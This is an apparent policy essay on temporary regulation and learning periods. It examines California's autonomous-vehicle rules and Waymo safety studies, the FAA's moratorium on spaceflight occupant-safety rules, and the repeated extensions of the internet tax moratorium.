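The DMV rewrote its rules on 28 April 2026, and several of the changes address problems that the Cruise case exposed. The DMV can now order the kind of fleet cut that Cruise made voluntarily. It can also limit a company's hours, keep it off certain roads or make it put safety drivers back in the cars.

In place of disengagements, companies must report:

- *Miles driven*, both in testing and in public service.
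- *Crashes*, in the federal format, under every type of permit.
- *System failures* that forced a safety driver to take over.
- *Immobilisations*, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it.
- *Hard braking* during tests on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

The rules count braking as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph. A car's computer can apply this test without anyone having to judge whether a takeover was justified.

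San Francisco officials complained in January 2023 about stalled cars that blocked traffic, sometimes for hours, but the DMV knew of such incidents only through social media and the news. Companies now have to report when a car is immobilised, for how long, and whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle, which will let the DMV calculate how often immobilisations happen per mile.

The DMV softened its proposals in response to industry comments. For example, companies no longer have to explain the cause of each braking event. They must describe their safety case, the structured argument that their car is safe enough, but they do not have to hand over all the evidence behind it. The DMV also dropped a plan to make them report material changes to the safety case within ten working days. It can still ask for more detail and consult outside experts, and the quality of its oversight will depend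 on how often it does.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also sets minimum test distances. An ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 before deployment. These distances provide little statistical evidence of safety. By the rule of three, even 50,000 miles without a crash is consistent with a crash rate as high as 60 per million miles, about 15 times the rate for human drivers in the Waymo comparison that follows. The requirement may still keep out companies that have barely tested their cars.

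### Waymo compared with human drivers

Crash reports are much more informative when combined with the number of miles driven. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which has allowed several comparisons with human drivers.

Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, published two studies in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing its cars with human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes were rare. The second study also found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

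A third study, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims, which do not depend on anyone filing a police report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars with modern safety technology, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

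Waymo employees helped to write all three. The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. The IIHS researchers merged duplicates among 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 to get 977 incidents. They removed cases that were not really crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the automated system. Then they read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

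Crash counts for automated cars and human drivers are not directly comparable, because companies had to report tiny scrapes, while human drivers do not report about half of their crashes. The first two Waymo studies partly corrected for this by adding an estimate of the crashes human drivers had not reported. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the automated cars' minor crashes. The two corrections rest on different assumptions, so it is reassuring that Waymo compares favourably with human drivers under both.

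After exclusions, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. This gives the rate cited earlier of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Treating the 64 crashes as independent events gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% for that reduction. The interval does not account for mistakes in judging which crashes to count. However, Waymo would have needed about 203 crashes to match the human rate, so the team would have to have wrongly excluded nearly 140 to eliminate the difference.

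The results varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change Waymo's rate by about half.

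Injury comparisons need more care because many Waymo cars drive empty between trips, and an empty car has no passengers to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes, but the share rose to 44% for driverless cars with someone inside. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo, and some of that reduction must also come from empty cars rather than better driving, though sparing passengers unnecessary trips is still a real benefit.

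The same study also used a measure that works for companies that do not publish their mileage. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, it compared how often the driverless car hit the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Without the dominant operator the figure was 14, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 45. If driverless cars are hit from behind more often because they brake abruptly, this comparison makes them look safer than they are.

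Even the IIHS study depends partly on the companies. Waymo supplied the driverless mileage, and the companies wrote the accounts that the researchers read. When *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to read such accounts, the model classified 7.5% of the crashes with an injury as too minor to report to the police because the company's text did not mention the injury. Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who searched only for "none" would find almost only Waymo crashes.

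These studies provide strong evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operated. The findings cannot be extended to other companies, and they do not settle the comparison for deaths, which would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving by the RAND calculation. Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable as fleets grow, because people have to read every account. A federal form with fields for mileage and for whether a crash would normally be reported to the police would remove much of this work.

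### Exemptions from vehicle standards

No federal standard sets how well driving software must perform, so a company needs an exemption only if it leaves out equipment that the federal vehicle standards require. Waymo's Jaguars meet those standards without an exemption because they have steering wheels, pedals and mirrors.

Under the main exemption procedure, NHTSA can let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles in any 12 months. An exemption for a new kind of vehicle normally lasts up to two years and can be renewed. In February 2020, Nuro's R2, a small delivery vehicle with no seats, became the first driverless vehicle to receive one. NHTSA let Nuro leave out the mirrors and the windscreen, but required it to report on how the vehicles performed and to inform the communities where it used them. General Motors applied for an exemption in 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a robotaxi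 without a steering wheel, but shelved the vehicle in 2024 before NHTSA decided.

A separate exemption programme covers research and demonstrations. It was open only to imported vehicles until April 2025, when NHTSA extended it to American-built ones (Mayer Brown, 2025). In August 2025, Amazon-owned Zoox received the first exemption under the extended programme, for a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

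NHTSA has written one general rule on vehicles of this kind. Since 2022, its crash-protection standards have allowed for vehicles without manual controls, which the old wording did not cover because it referred to a driver's seat and a steering wheel. But the agency proposed the rule in March 2020, only weeks after Nuro received its exemption, so operating data from Nuro cannot have prompted it. NHTSA's engineers could find most of the outdated wording by reading the standards. Further revisions are under way, and PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Extends Self-Driving Crash Report Requests* (2026) mentions one to the standard on tyres and load labels.

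For years, Congress has considered raising the cap on exemptions. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate did not pass its own version. NHTSA still runs the crash-reporting order under its general powers. The order lasts three years from April 2025, so the duty to report will end in April 2028 unless NHTSA acts. The agency had announced before the 2025 amendment that it would propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but in May 2026 it was still only planning one. California requires companies to keep reporting in the federal format even if the federal duty ends.

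NHTSA has not proposed its own standard for how well driving software must perform. In early 2026 it asked for public comments on a draft United Nations regulation for automated driving, to help the government decide its position.

### Where the learning came from

Without permission to drive on public roads, there would have been no miles or crashes to study. But Arizona gave permission in 2016 and learned about Uber's weaknesses only when somebody died. The federal rules for a car like Waymo's were much the same in 2020 as in 2022, except for the new duty to report crashes. That duty has since produced a public record of 2,450 distinct crashes, by the count in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*.

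Part of the improvement would have come anyway as fleets grew. Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, and the same reporting duty in 2018 would have collected far fewer crashes. But more driving does not explain why the public can read about crashes that companies did not want to publicise. Exemptions from vehicle standards contributed very little by comparison, because they covered few vehicles and no general rule can be traced to their results.

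The strongest objection to mainly crediting the reporting duty is that the best safety comparisons also depend on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. A company with a good safety record has good reason to publish its mileage, while one with a bad record can withhold it. California's new rules should end that choice within the state, but researchers will benefit only if the DMV publishes the figures in a usable form.

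Recall and permit powers mattered because they let regulators act on the reports. Federal regulators have mostly corrected one company's software at a time. California went further and changed its general rules after its experience with Cruise. In 2023 it had to ask Cruise to cut its fleet, but in November 2026 it could order Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways while letting them continue on city streets.

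## Barring the regulator from making rules: commercial human spaceflight

The FAA can do much less to protect people aboard private spacecraft than regulators of driverless cars, who could answer crash reports with recalls, suspensions and new rules. The U.S. Congress first gave the FAA authority over occupants' safety in the *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004*, but the act also postponed most of that authority for eight years. Congress has since extended the delay eight times, and it now ends on 1 January 2028.

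When the act became law on 23 December 2004, only one private craft, SpaceShipOne, had carried anyone into space. In the act's findings, Congress described space travel as inherently risky and said that rules should evolve with the industry, so that they neither stifle technology nor expose people to avoidable risks. The findings mention investment and safety but not collecting evidence. Congress added the phrase "learning period" to the statute in 2015, as a heading, and Thierer and others now apply it to AI.

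### What the FAA can regulate

The U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* contains the current version of the bar. Until 2028 the FAA may restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice only if it has killed or seriously injured someone on a commercial human spaceflight, or has contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of doing so. The agency must describe the incident when it issues the rule.

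The FAA can therefore respond to an accident or a near miss, but not to an engineer's calculation that one is likely. A critic in Congress compared this to what people in aviation call the "tombstone mentality", in which regulators wait for a disaster before they act.

The bar doesn't affect the FAA's power to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* lists requirements that also help protect those on board. Operators must train their crews, provide life support and fire suppression, and show in a test flight that the vehicle works before any passenger boards. But the FAA does not certify the vehicle as safe for carrying people.

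Passengers must give informed consent instead. The operator must tell them in writing about the known hazards, warn them that there may be unknown ones, and give them the safety record of its own vehicle and of every other vehicle that has carried people to space. It must also tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle. Passengers can ask questions before they sign, and the FAA checks the paperwork before launch.

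They also sign waivers giving up claims against the other parties to the flight. Supporters of moratoria often point out that people can still sue while new rules are on hold, but the waivers weaken that protection here.

Passengers may also be unable to give well-informed consent. Two researchers who studied the industry for RAND wrote that passengers "may not have sufficient information to reasonably assess" its safety, according to Inside Outer Space's *Report flags safety of commercial space travel*. An operator can disclose its whole safety record and still give passengers very little information, because the record covers so few flights.

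### Eight extensions

| Became law | New end date | What Congress changed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2012 | 1 October 2015 | The date |
| 30 September 2015 | 1 April 2016 | The date |
| 25 November 2015 | 1 October 2023 | The date, with new duties to report on standards and readiness |
| 30 September 2023 | 1 January 2024 | The date |
| 26 December 2023 | 9 March 2024 | The date |
| 8 March 2024 | 11 May 2024 | The date |
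| 16 May 2024 | 1 January 2025 | The date |
| 23 December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | The date |

The original period would have ended in December 2012. Seven of the eight extensions replaced one date with another, and the amended text includes no reason for the change. The last extension was part of the annual defence act and required no new reports.

The long extension of 2015 has the clearest rationale. A vice president of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, an industry group, told Aerospace America in 2024 that people had expected far more vehicles and missions by 2023. In 2023 and 2024 Congress considered but did not enact longer extensions. A House bill would have extended the bar to 2031 to give companies more time to "innovate and grow the sector", and a Senate bill would have added five years and directed industry and government to draft rules together.

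According to the dates in the Code, the bar lapsed for five days in May 2024. The FAA proposed no rule in that time and could hardly have done so, because the committee advising it on what to propose was still working.

The end date has not moved in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), updated on 17 November, describes the choice between extending the moratorium again and letting it expire, but mentions no bill to extend it. The FAA has been working on other space rules. According to Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026), it proposed five changes to launch licensing in October and three more in November, on aborting flights and on the risk from spacecraft that break up on reentry. It plans a larger overhaul of licensing in 2027.

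### Fifty-one missions and one fatal crash

By May 2025 American companies had flown 51 licensed or permitted missions with people on board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). They flew only 15 of these between 2004 and the end of 2020, then 27 in the next three and a half years. Congress set the original learning period at eight years, when it needed to set a number of flights. After SpaceShipOne's flights in 2004, no American company took anyone to space until 2018, so the original period would have ended with no new spaceflights to learn from.

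No passenger or government astronaut has died on a commercial mission, but one of the 36 suborbital flights ended in a fatal accident. None of the 15 or so orbital flights did, which rules out only a fatal accident rate above about 18%, at 95% confidence. NASA requires the companies it hires to carry its astronauts to show that their designs have an estimated risk of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270.

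On 31 October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight over California, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the co-pilot had unlocked the movable tail too early. It blamed the builder, Scaled Composites, for not protecting the craft against a single human error.

This is the only event so far that has met the conditions for a rule during the learning period, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FAA did not write one, and the investigators did not recommend new regulations. Banning that tail mechanism would have done little to make other vehicles safer. The wider lesson, that designers should assume a pilot will sometimes make a mistake, applies to every crewed spacecraft. But the exception lets the FAA prohibit a feature that has caused harm, and it probably doesn't let the agency require every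 company to analyse its design for human error.

### Standards and safety data

The 2015 law relied on companies to develop voluntary consensus standards, technical requirements that an industry agrees on but companies need not follow. By the time RAND reported in 2023, standards organisations had published 20 that relate to commercial spaceflight. RAND could not confirm from public information that companies had consistently adopted them, according to Behind the Black's *Report recommends Congress allow full regulation of commercial human spaceflight*. Even the Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee (COMSTAC), on which all the American operators sat, described the industry's use of published safety standards as "minimal".

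The FAA argued that the lack of rules was partly to blame for the slow progress on standards. A regulation that sets a required level of performance gives companies a reason to agree on a standard for meeting it, and without the regulation they can put off the work. Industry representatives replied that standards were developing about as fast as the industry. RAND did not find that the moratorium had helped to produce standards, although a study of one small industry can't show how many there would have been without the moratorium.

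Companies were also reluctant to share safety data. Airlines that volunteer safety information to the government have specific legal protection against its release, but spaceflight companies have no equivalent and worry about helping competitors. This makes the exception for near misses less useful, because the FAA cannot act on a close call it hasn't heard about. A former head of the FAA's space office told Aerospace America that it would be tragic if each company had to learn for itself what others had already learned "the hard way".

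The FAA recorded some of what it learned in the second version of its voluntary *Recommended Practices for Human Space Flight Occupant Safety*, published in September 2023. The document attributes the changes to early commercial flights and to NASA's Commercial Crew programme, under which companies fly astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA's contracts require those companies to meet its safety standards. Some of the FAA's best material therefore came from a programme with binding requirements, and the FAA would have had access to it even without a learning period.

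### How to tell when an industry is ready

In 2015 Congress asked for measures that might show when the industry and the government were ready for a new safety framework, and the FAA produced a set in 2017. The industry measures included why people were flying, how many suppliers there were, whether insurers would cover the flights, and whether companies shared safety data and followed agreed standards. The government measures covered the FAA's expertise and its legal authority. The FAA judged its authority by the status of the learning period, so the bar on rulemaking itself counted as a sign that the government was not ready for the bar to end.

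The FAA said it had designed the indicators to give Congress "maximum flexibility". None of them had a pass mark, so Congress could have decided either way in almost any state of the industry.

The same law required an independent review, and the FAA hired RAND to do it. Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, reviewed public documents and interviewed people from government, industry and standards organisations. They found that many of the FAA's indicators were too vague to measure and that companies treated much of the relevant data as proprietary. Interviewees struggled to name any threshold at which the moratorium should end. Most thought some parts of the industry might be ready for some kinds of rule while others were not.

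They then assessed readiness by five factors, using a framework from the energy sector:

- whether companies understand the regulatory process and have access to it;
- how certain future regulation is;
- whether rules could support both safety and the development of the technology;
- the environmental effects, costs and security issues that rules would raise;
- whether the rules would be politically and socially acceptable.

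They added that somebody also has to judge how much risk a passenger, rather than a company, ought to bear.

Ligor and colleagues advised Congress to let the moratorium expire, give the FAA more resources, continue the work on standards and set up rulemaking committees with industry. They did not recommend any particular rule or say when one should take effect. They argued convincingly that waiting longer would not settle whether the industry was ready, because nobody had defined readiness well enough. But I don't think they proved that it had become ready, since their five factors are no easier to measure than the FAA's indicators.

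### Too few vehicles, and too different

The companies mainly argue that there is too little shared experience on which to base common rules. By late August 2024, Blue Origin, SpaceX and Virgin Galactic had carried 78 passengers between them, not counting employees and founders. Their vehicles include capsules that descend under parachutes and a piloted winged craft, and other companies are developing more designs. The Commercial Spaceflight Federation's vice president feared that rules written now would favor the vehicles already flying over later ones. A SpaceX executive told the Senate in 2023 that premature rules could freeze the industry at an early stage and delay technology that would make it safer.

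A former president of Sierra Space, which is building a spaceplane, wanted "several hundred flights" of any one design before the learning period ended. From 2021 to mid-2024, all three companies together made about eight flights a year. At that pace, 300 flights would take nearly 40 years, even if a single design made all of them. COMSTAC also expected that readiness could take decades.

The differences between vehicles are a strong argument against detailed design rules. They are a much weaker argument against rules that set a result and let each company decide how to achieve it, which is the kind the FAA says it would write. They hardly matter for reporting, because a capsule and a spaceplane can both have near misses that other companies need to know about. RAND suggested data-sharing as a possible subject for regulation. Some equipment rules also seem to suit different designs. The same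 former Sierra Space president, who opposed ending the learning period, called a requirement for adequate seat restraints "a no-brainer", given what NASA had learned from its two shuttle disasters.

The position of the FAA's own committee on occupant safety was closer to that of the companies. The agency set it up in April 2023 to advise on future rules. Its co-chairs came from the FAA and Axiom Space, which is developing a private space station. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Occupant Safety Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Membership List* (2023) also includes people from Boeing, Sierra Space and Virgin Galactic. In April 2025 the committee reported that it saw no urgent need for a new safety framework, because the industry was still at an early stage. It recommended better indicators of readiness and a permanent advisory committee. Also in 2025, the FAA disbanded COMSTAC, and by November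 2026 the agency had no formal body for hearing from the industry.

The companies knew more about their vehicles than anyone else on the committee could, so their views deserve weight. But they would also bear the cost of any new rules, and outsiders had little data to check their claims against.

### The rule comes years after the bar ends

In 2023 the FAA estimated that publishing a final rule would take about five years from that April, when the committee started work. The bar on rulemaking was then due to end in October 2023, so even without another extension, passengers would have waited until about April 2028 for a final rule, four and a half years later. The FAA has to draft a proposal, estimate its costs and benefits, publish it, consider the comments and write the final version. Its drone rule has already taken 16 months to get from the proposal to White House review.

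Congress then extended the bar to within four months of when the FAA had expected to finish. The committee was due to take 18 months of the five years, leaving three and a half years for everything else. If the FAA starts drafting on 1 January 2028 and keeps to that schedule, it will publish a final rule in the middle of 2031. If it has to start again with a new committee, the rule will come in early 2033. Until then, the present system of informed consent will continue by default, although the FAA will be allowed to propose an alternative once the bar expires.

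The statute bars the FAA from proposing most occupant-safety rules, but not from preparing them. Since 2015 it has expressly allowed the agency to discuss possible rules and performance standards with companies beforehand. The FAA could have a draft ready for the first working day of 2028, but it has little reason to assign scarce staff to a draft that Congress may prevent it from publishing. A retired general who led the space office from 2019 to 2022 doubted that the work would be a priority if another extension looked likely, because the office was short of people and had licences to process. He also said the office had little expertise in systems that keep people alive, since it didn't regulate them. Companies cite the same shortages as a reason to extend the bar, although the agency will struggle to justify hiring passenger-safety experts while it cannot regulate passenger safety.

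The general worried more about an accident, especially one that killed a well-known passenger. The FAA could then act at once and would face great pressure to do so, with no rule prepared. He recalled that the agency had written its current launch-licensing regulation to an exceptionally short deadline, with too little time to involve the industry fully. The FAA began proposing to simplify that regulation in October 2026.

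## Expiry and renewal: sunset clauses and the internet tax moratorium

Congress has extended its ban on new spaceflight safety rules eight times. It also extended a ban on certain state and local internet taxes eight times before making it permanent in 2016. Both bans began with an end date so that a later Congress would have to decide whether to renew them. The histories of the tax ban and a similar World Trade Organization (WTO) ban on customs duties give some idea of how much evidence goes into such decisions.

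### What an end date can do

An ordinary law stays in force until someone gathers enough votes to change it. With a sunset clause, the law's supporters have to win another vote to keep it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) explain that under some clauses the law simply expires, while others call for a vote on whether to keep or end it. Many governments put such clauses in their COVID-19 laws so that restrictions would last no longer than necessary.

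Legislators should know more about a new risk or technology when they vote on renewing a law than when they first voted on it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, defends temporary statutes partly for this reason. His case study is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks. Insurers who want this support to continue have a reason to show Congress how the market has developed, although they are likely to choose the figures that help them.

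In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses tend not to give legislators better information or more flexibility. She also rejects the claim that renewals make Congress face a law's full cost, since exceptions to the budget rules and shifting baselines weaken that discipline.

A sunset clause sets a date for a decision but produces no data. Experimental legislation is more ambitious, because a government tries out a rule for a limited time and then evaluates the results. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), the law professor Sofia Ranchordás argued that both methods could help the law keep up with society, though they would create some temporary uncertainty. She is more critical of how governments run such experiments in her later work, *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), where she writes that if an experiment is badly designed,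 nobody can tell whether the rule caused the results or whether they would apply elsewhere.

American states have used sunset clauses mostly to make legislatures review government agencies. Colorado passed the first broad sunset law in 1976, and 36 states eventually had one. Many legislatures became dissatisfied with the process, and by 1992 only 22 states still used it.

Jones and Quandt found in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that end dates for agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though the gains varied considerably between states. End dates for individual rules helped only if legislators reviewed the rules seriously and a rule would actually lapse unless they acted, and otherwise became symbolic.

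However, economic gains don't show that anybody learned anything. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that makes the legislature's threat to close an agency credible. An agency under that threat may do what legislators want even if their review is superficial.

### Why renewal is often easy

Suppose an exemption saves ten companies $10 million a year each and costs 100 million people $2 a year each. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but each company can afford a lobbyist, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator about $2. When the exemption comes up for renewal, legislators will hear mostly from the companies.

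The choice of default can also favour those who benefit from an exemption. As with Canada's crypto platforms, people come to depend on the exemption, so letting it lapse looks like a new burden even if the legislature only promised it for three years. A legislature that doesn't want to decide can postpone the argument by passing a short extension.

Renewal is easier still if it is part of a bill that has to pass. A senator might oppose an extension on its own and still vote for a 1,000-page bill that contains it, because rejecting the bill would shut down the government. An extension can become law this way even if a majority would have voted against it separately, and without anyone having to defend it in debate.

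### What the 1998 law barred

In the late 1990s, thousands of state and local governments had the power to tax the internet, which crossed all their borders. Congress feared a patchwork of "unpredictable and overly burdensome" taxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021). Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act on 21 October 1998, as part of an omnibus spending act.

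For three years, states and local governments could not impose:

- *new taxes on internet access*, such as a sales tax on the monthly bill from an internet provider;
- *multiple taxes* on electronic commerce, where two states tax the same sale and neither gives credit for the tax paid to the other;
- *discriminatory taxes* on electronic commerce, such as a higher rate on a book bought from a shop's website than on the same book bought in the shop.

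The act did not change ordinary sales tax. A state that charged 6% on books in shops could charge 6% on books sold online, if it could get the seller to collect the tax. States could still tax internet companies' income and property, and the U.S. Senate committee that reported the bill noted that states could also continue to tax telephone services and cable television. Thirteen states that already taxed internet access could keep doing so.

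The internet tax moratorium was narrower than the ten-year bar on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025. It restricted one kind of tax and required equal treatment for the rest.

Congress put no federal agency in charge of the law. The Multistate Tax Commission's *White Paper Section on Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2026) points out that no agency may even issue guidance on it, so the courts decide what it means. In 2019, for example, an Illinois court held that streaming a film at home is not "similar" to using a jukebox or pinball machine in public, which let Chicago apply its 9% amusement tax to streaming. The law also had no regulator to monitor how the ban affected prices, internet use or state budgets.

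### Eight extensions and a permanent ban

The dates and changes below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

| Became law | New end date | What Congress changed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2001 | 1 November 2003 | The date |
| 3 December 2004 | 1 November 2007 | The date and the definition of internet access; it also ordered a study |
| 31 October 2007 | 1 November 2014 | The date and the definition; states that had dropped their access taxes could not bring them back |
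| 19 September 2014 | 11 December 2014 | The date |
| 16 December 2014 | 1 October 2015 | The date |
| 30 September 2015 | 11 December 2015 | The date |
| 11 December 2015 | 22 December 2015 | The date |
| 18 December 2015 | 1 October 2016 | The date |
| 24 February 2016 | None | Made the ban permanent; the remaining state access taxes had to end by 30 June 2020 |

The three-year ban remained a temporary measure for more than 17 years. Congress put each of the last five extensions in a spending bill, and one of them lasted 11 days.

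The renewals of 2004 and 2007 were more thoughtful than the rest. Some states had begun to tax DSL, a fast internet connection over telephone lines, arguing that it was a telephone service. In 2004 Congress brought DSL under the ban and let states tax phone calls made over the internet. The 2007 renewal followed months of hearings and debate on whether to let the ban lapse, extend it or make it permanent, according to The Tax Adviser (2015). Congress evidently learned how states and companies were interpreting its definitions, and corrected those definitions.

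The ban lapsed twice, for several weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from 1 November 2003. In 2004 Congress backdated the renewed ban to cover the whole second gap. A state considering a new access tax during a lapse had to expect that Congress would cancel it retroactively. Internet providers therefore had little to fear from the end date. By Jones and Quandt's reasoning, that would make the end date mostly symbolic.

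The permanent ban also passed as part of a larger bill, this time on customs, which the Senate approved by 75 votes to 20, the Journal of Accountancy reported. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois opposed the ban and held up the vote. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Internet to Remain Free from Taxation* (2016), he gave way after the majority leader promised a separate vote on another internet tax bill. The deal did not depend on whether the ban had made the internet cheaper or more widely used.

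The exemption for existing taxes probably also made renewal easier, because states that relied on access taxes could keep them. Some states gave up the taxes voluntarily, and by 2016 only seven still had them: Hawaii, New Mexico, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin. North Dakota had already voted to end its tax in 2017, and the other six lost theirs in 2020.

### Nineteen commissioners

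Congress planned to learn something during the original three-year ban. The 1998 act created the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce and gave it 18 months to study how governments should tax and treat internet sales. The deadline was sensible because it left Congress about a year and a half to consider the findings before the ban expired.

Three of the 19 members represented the federal government, eight represented state and local governments, and eight were meant to represent business and consumers. A formal recommendation needed two thirds of the members, or 13 votes.

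In March 2000 the commission reached that number on the easier subjects. Fifteen members supported measures to help poor families get online, 16 supported studying the privacy risks of collecting taxes on internet sales, and 18 supported a standstill on tariffs.

The proposals on domestic taxes got only 11 votes. They would have made the ban on access taxes permanent, extended the ban on multiple and discriminatory taxes for five years, and exempted digital goods and their physical equivalents from sales tax in the meantime. Six business executives voted for them, along with two Virginia politicians, a California tax official and two members who favoured limits on taxation. Five state and local representatives voted against, and the three federal members abstained.

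Eleven members voted for the tax proposals, which was 58% of all 19 members but 69% of the 16 who voted yes or no. If the two-thirds rule had counted only yes and no votes, the proposals would have become formal recommendations, even though most of the members who represented states and local governments opposed them.

Michael Leavitt, then governor of Utah and one of the five opponents, blamed the choice of members. The Leavitt Center's *Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce* explains that nobody on the commission represented local shops, which had to charge sales tax while competing with websites that often did not, and that consumer groups had no real representative either. Leavitt thought including even one retailer might have led to a consensus. The centre also criticises the business members for insisting on an all-or-nothing package, because they lost a possible agreement on telephone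 taxes as a result.

The commission voted 10 to 8 to send its report to Congress. Some members from the states complained the report would leave out minority views, and others said the process had not followed Congress's instructions.

The commission also lacked data, which better membership would not have fixed. It had estimates that states collected $140 million in sales and use taxes on online retail purchases in 1999 and missed another $525 million. (Customers owe use tax to their own state when the seller has not charged sales tax, but few pay it.) Two studies predicted losses of about $3.5 billion in 2003, less than 2% of all sales and use tax revenue. But the commission said it had no data on how many remote sellers were collecting tax from consumers, and that it was too early to predict the trend. The estimates also concerned ordinary sales tax, which the moratorium did not affect,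 so they were of little use for deciding whether to renew the moratorium.

The House Commerce Committee held a hearing on the report in April 2000. House Speaker Dennis Hastert said Congress would soon vote to extend the moratorium for five years. The extension that became law in 2001 lasted two years and changed nothing else. Congress took 16 years to adopt the majority's main proposal, a permanent ban on access taxes.

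### What the ban cost, and whether it got people online

The exemption for 13 states gave researchers a comparison group, which most moratoria lack. They could compare states that taxed internet access with states that did not, under the same federal law and with the same technology. They could also compare internet use in a state before and after it dropped its tax. The comparison group was largely an accident, because Congress had created the exemption to protect state budgets. It was also imperfect, because the taxing states differed from the others in many ways.

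In 2004 Congress told its auditors at GAO to study how the ban affected state revenue and the spread of broadband. GAO published two reports in 2006, in time for the next renewal. In the second, it modelled which households bought broadband. The effect of access taxes was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, and might have been due to other differences between the states. The Leavitt Center also refers to studies that found no overall reduction in internet use in states that taxed access, but it doesn't name them.

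A small effect is plausible. A 6% tax on a $40 monthly bill adds $2.40, which would put off some poor households but few others. In a 2013 survey that the Congressional Research Service cites, 24% of adults earning under $30,000 did not use the internet, compared with 4% of those earning over $75,000. Only about 6% of non-users gave the cost of access as their reason.

Estimates of lost revenue ranged widely because they covered different taxes. Around 2003, the Congressional Budget Office calculated that the ten states then taxing access under the exemption would lose $80 million to $120 million a year if the exemption ended, according to Fox News' *States Have Chance to Tax Internet After Moratorium Expires*. Critics of the ban, who counted existing taxes on DSL in at least 27 states and local governments, warned of $9 billion in losses over several years.

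The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposed the ban, later estimated that states could raise up to $6.5 billion a year if all of them applied their sales taxes to internet access. The seven states that still taxed access, with about 49 million of the country's 319 million people, collected $563 million a year. At the same rate per person, all the states together would have raised about $3.6 billion. Even this is probably too high, because several states had chosen to drop their taxes and California had passed its own ban in 1999.

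There is little sign that any of this evidence influenced the renewals. The Congressional Research Service attributes changes in the law to new technology, its overlap with telephone services, and disputes over state autonomy. It describes GAO's reports but does not connect any later change with them. Members of Congress may well have read the reports before the 2007 renewal, since they had more than a year to do so. The five extensions of 2014 and 2015 changed only the expiry date. By then GAO's work on broadband was more than eight years old, and the internet had changed greatly.

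### The case for a permanent ban

Congress may still have made the right decision. The ban on discriminatory taxes rests on the principle that a state should tax the same book at the same rate wherever the customer buys it, and few people would want eight years of data before accepting that. The ban on multiple taxes is similar, so Congress could reasonably have made both permanent in 1998.

The ban on access taxes depended more on facts, but it was fairly cheap and easy to follow. Without it, an internet provider could have faced thousands of tax jurisdictions (estimates range from 7,600 to 14,500). States that lost the revenue could tax other things instead. The internet flourished under the ban, so a legislator in 2016 could sensibly have kept an arrangement that was working.

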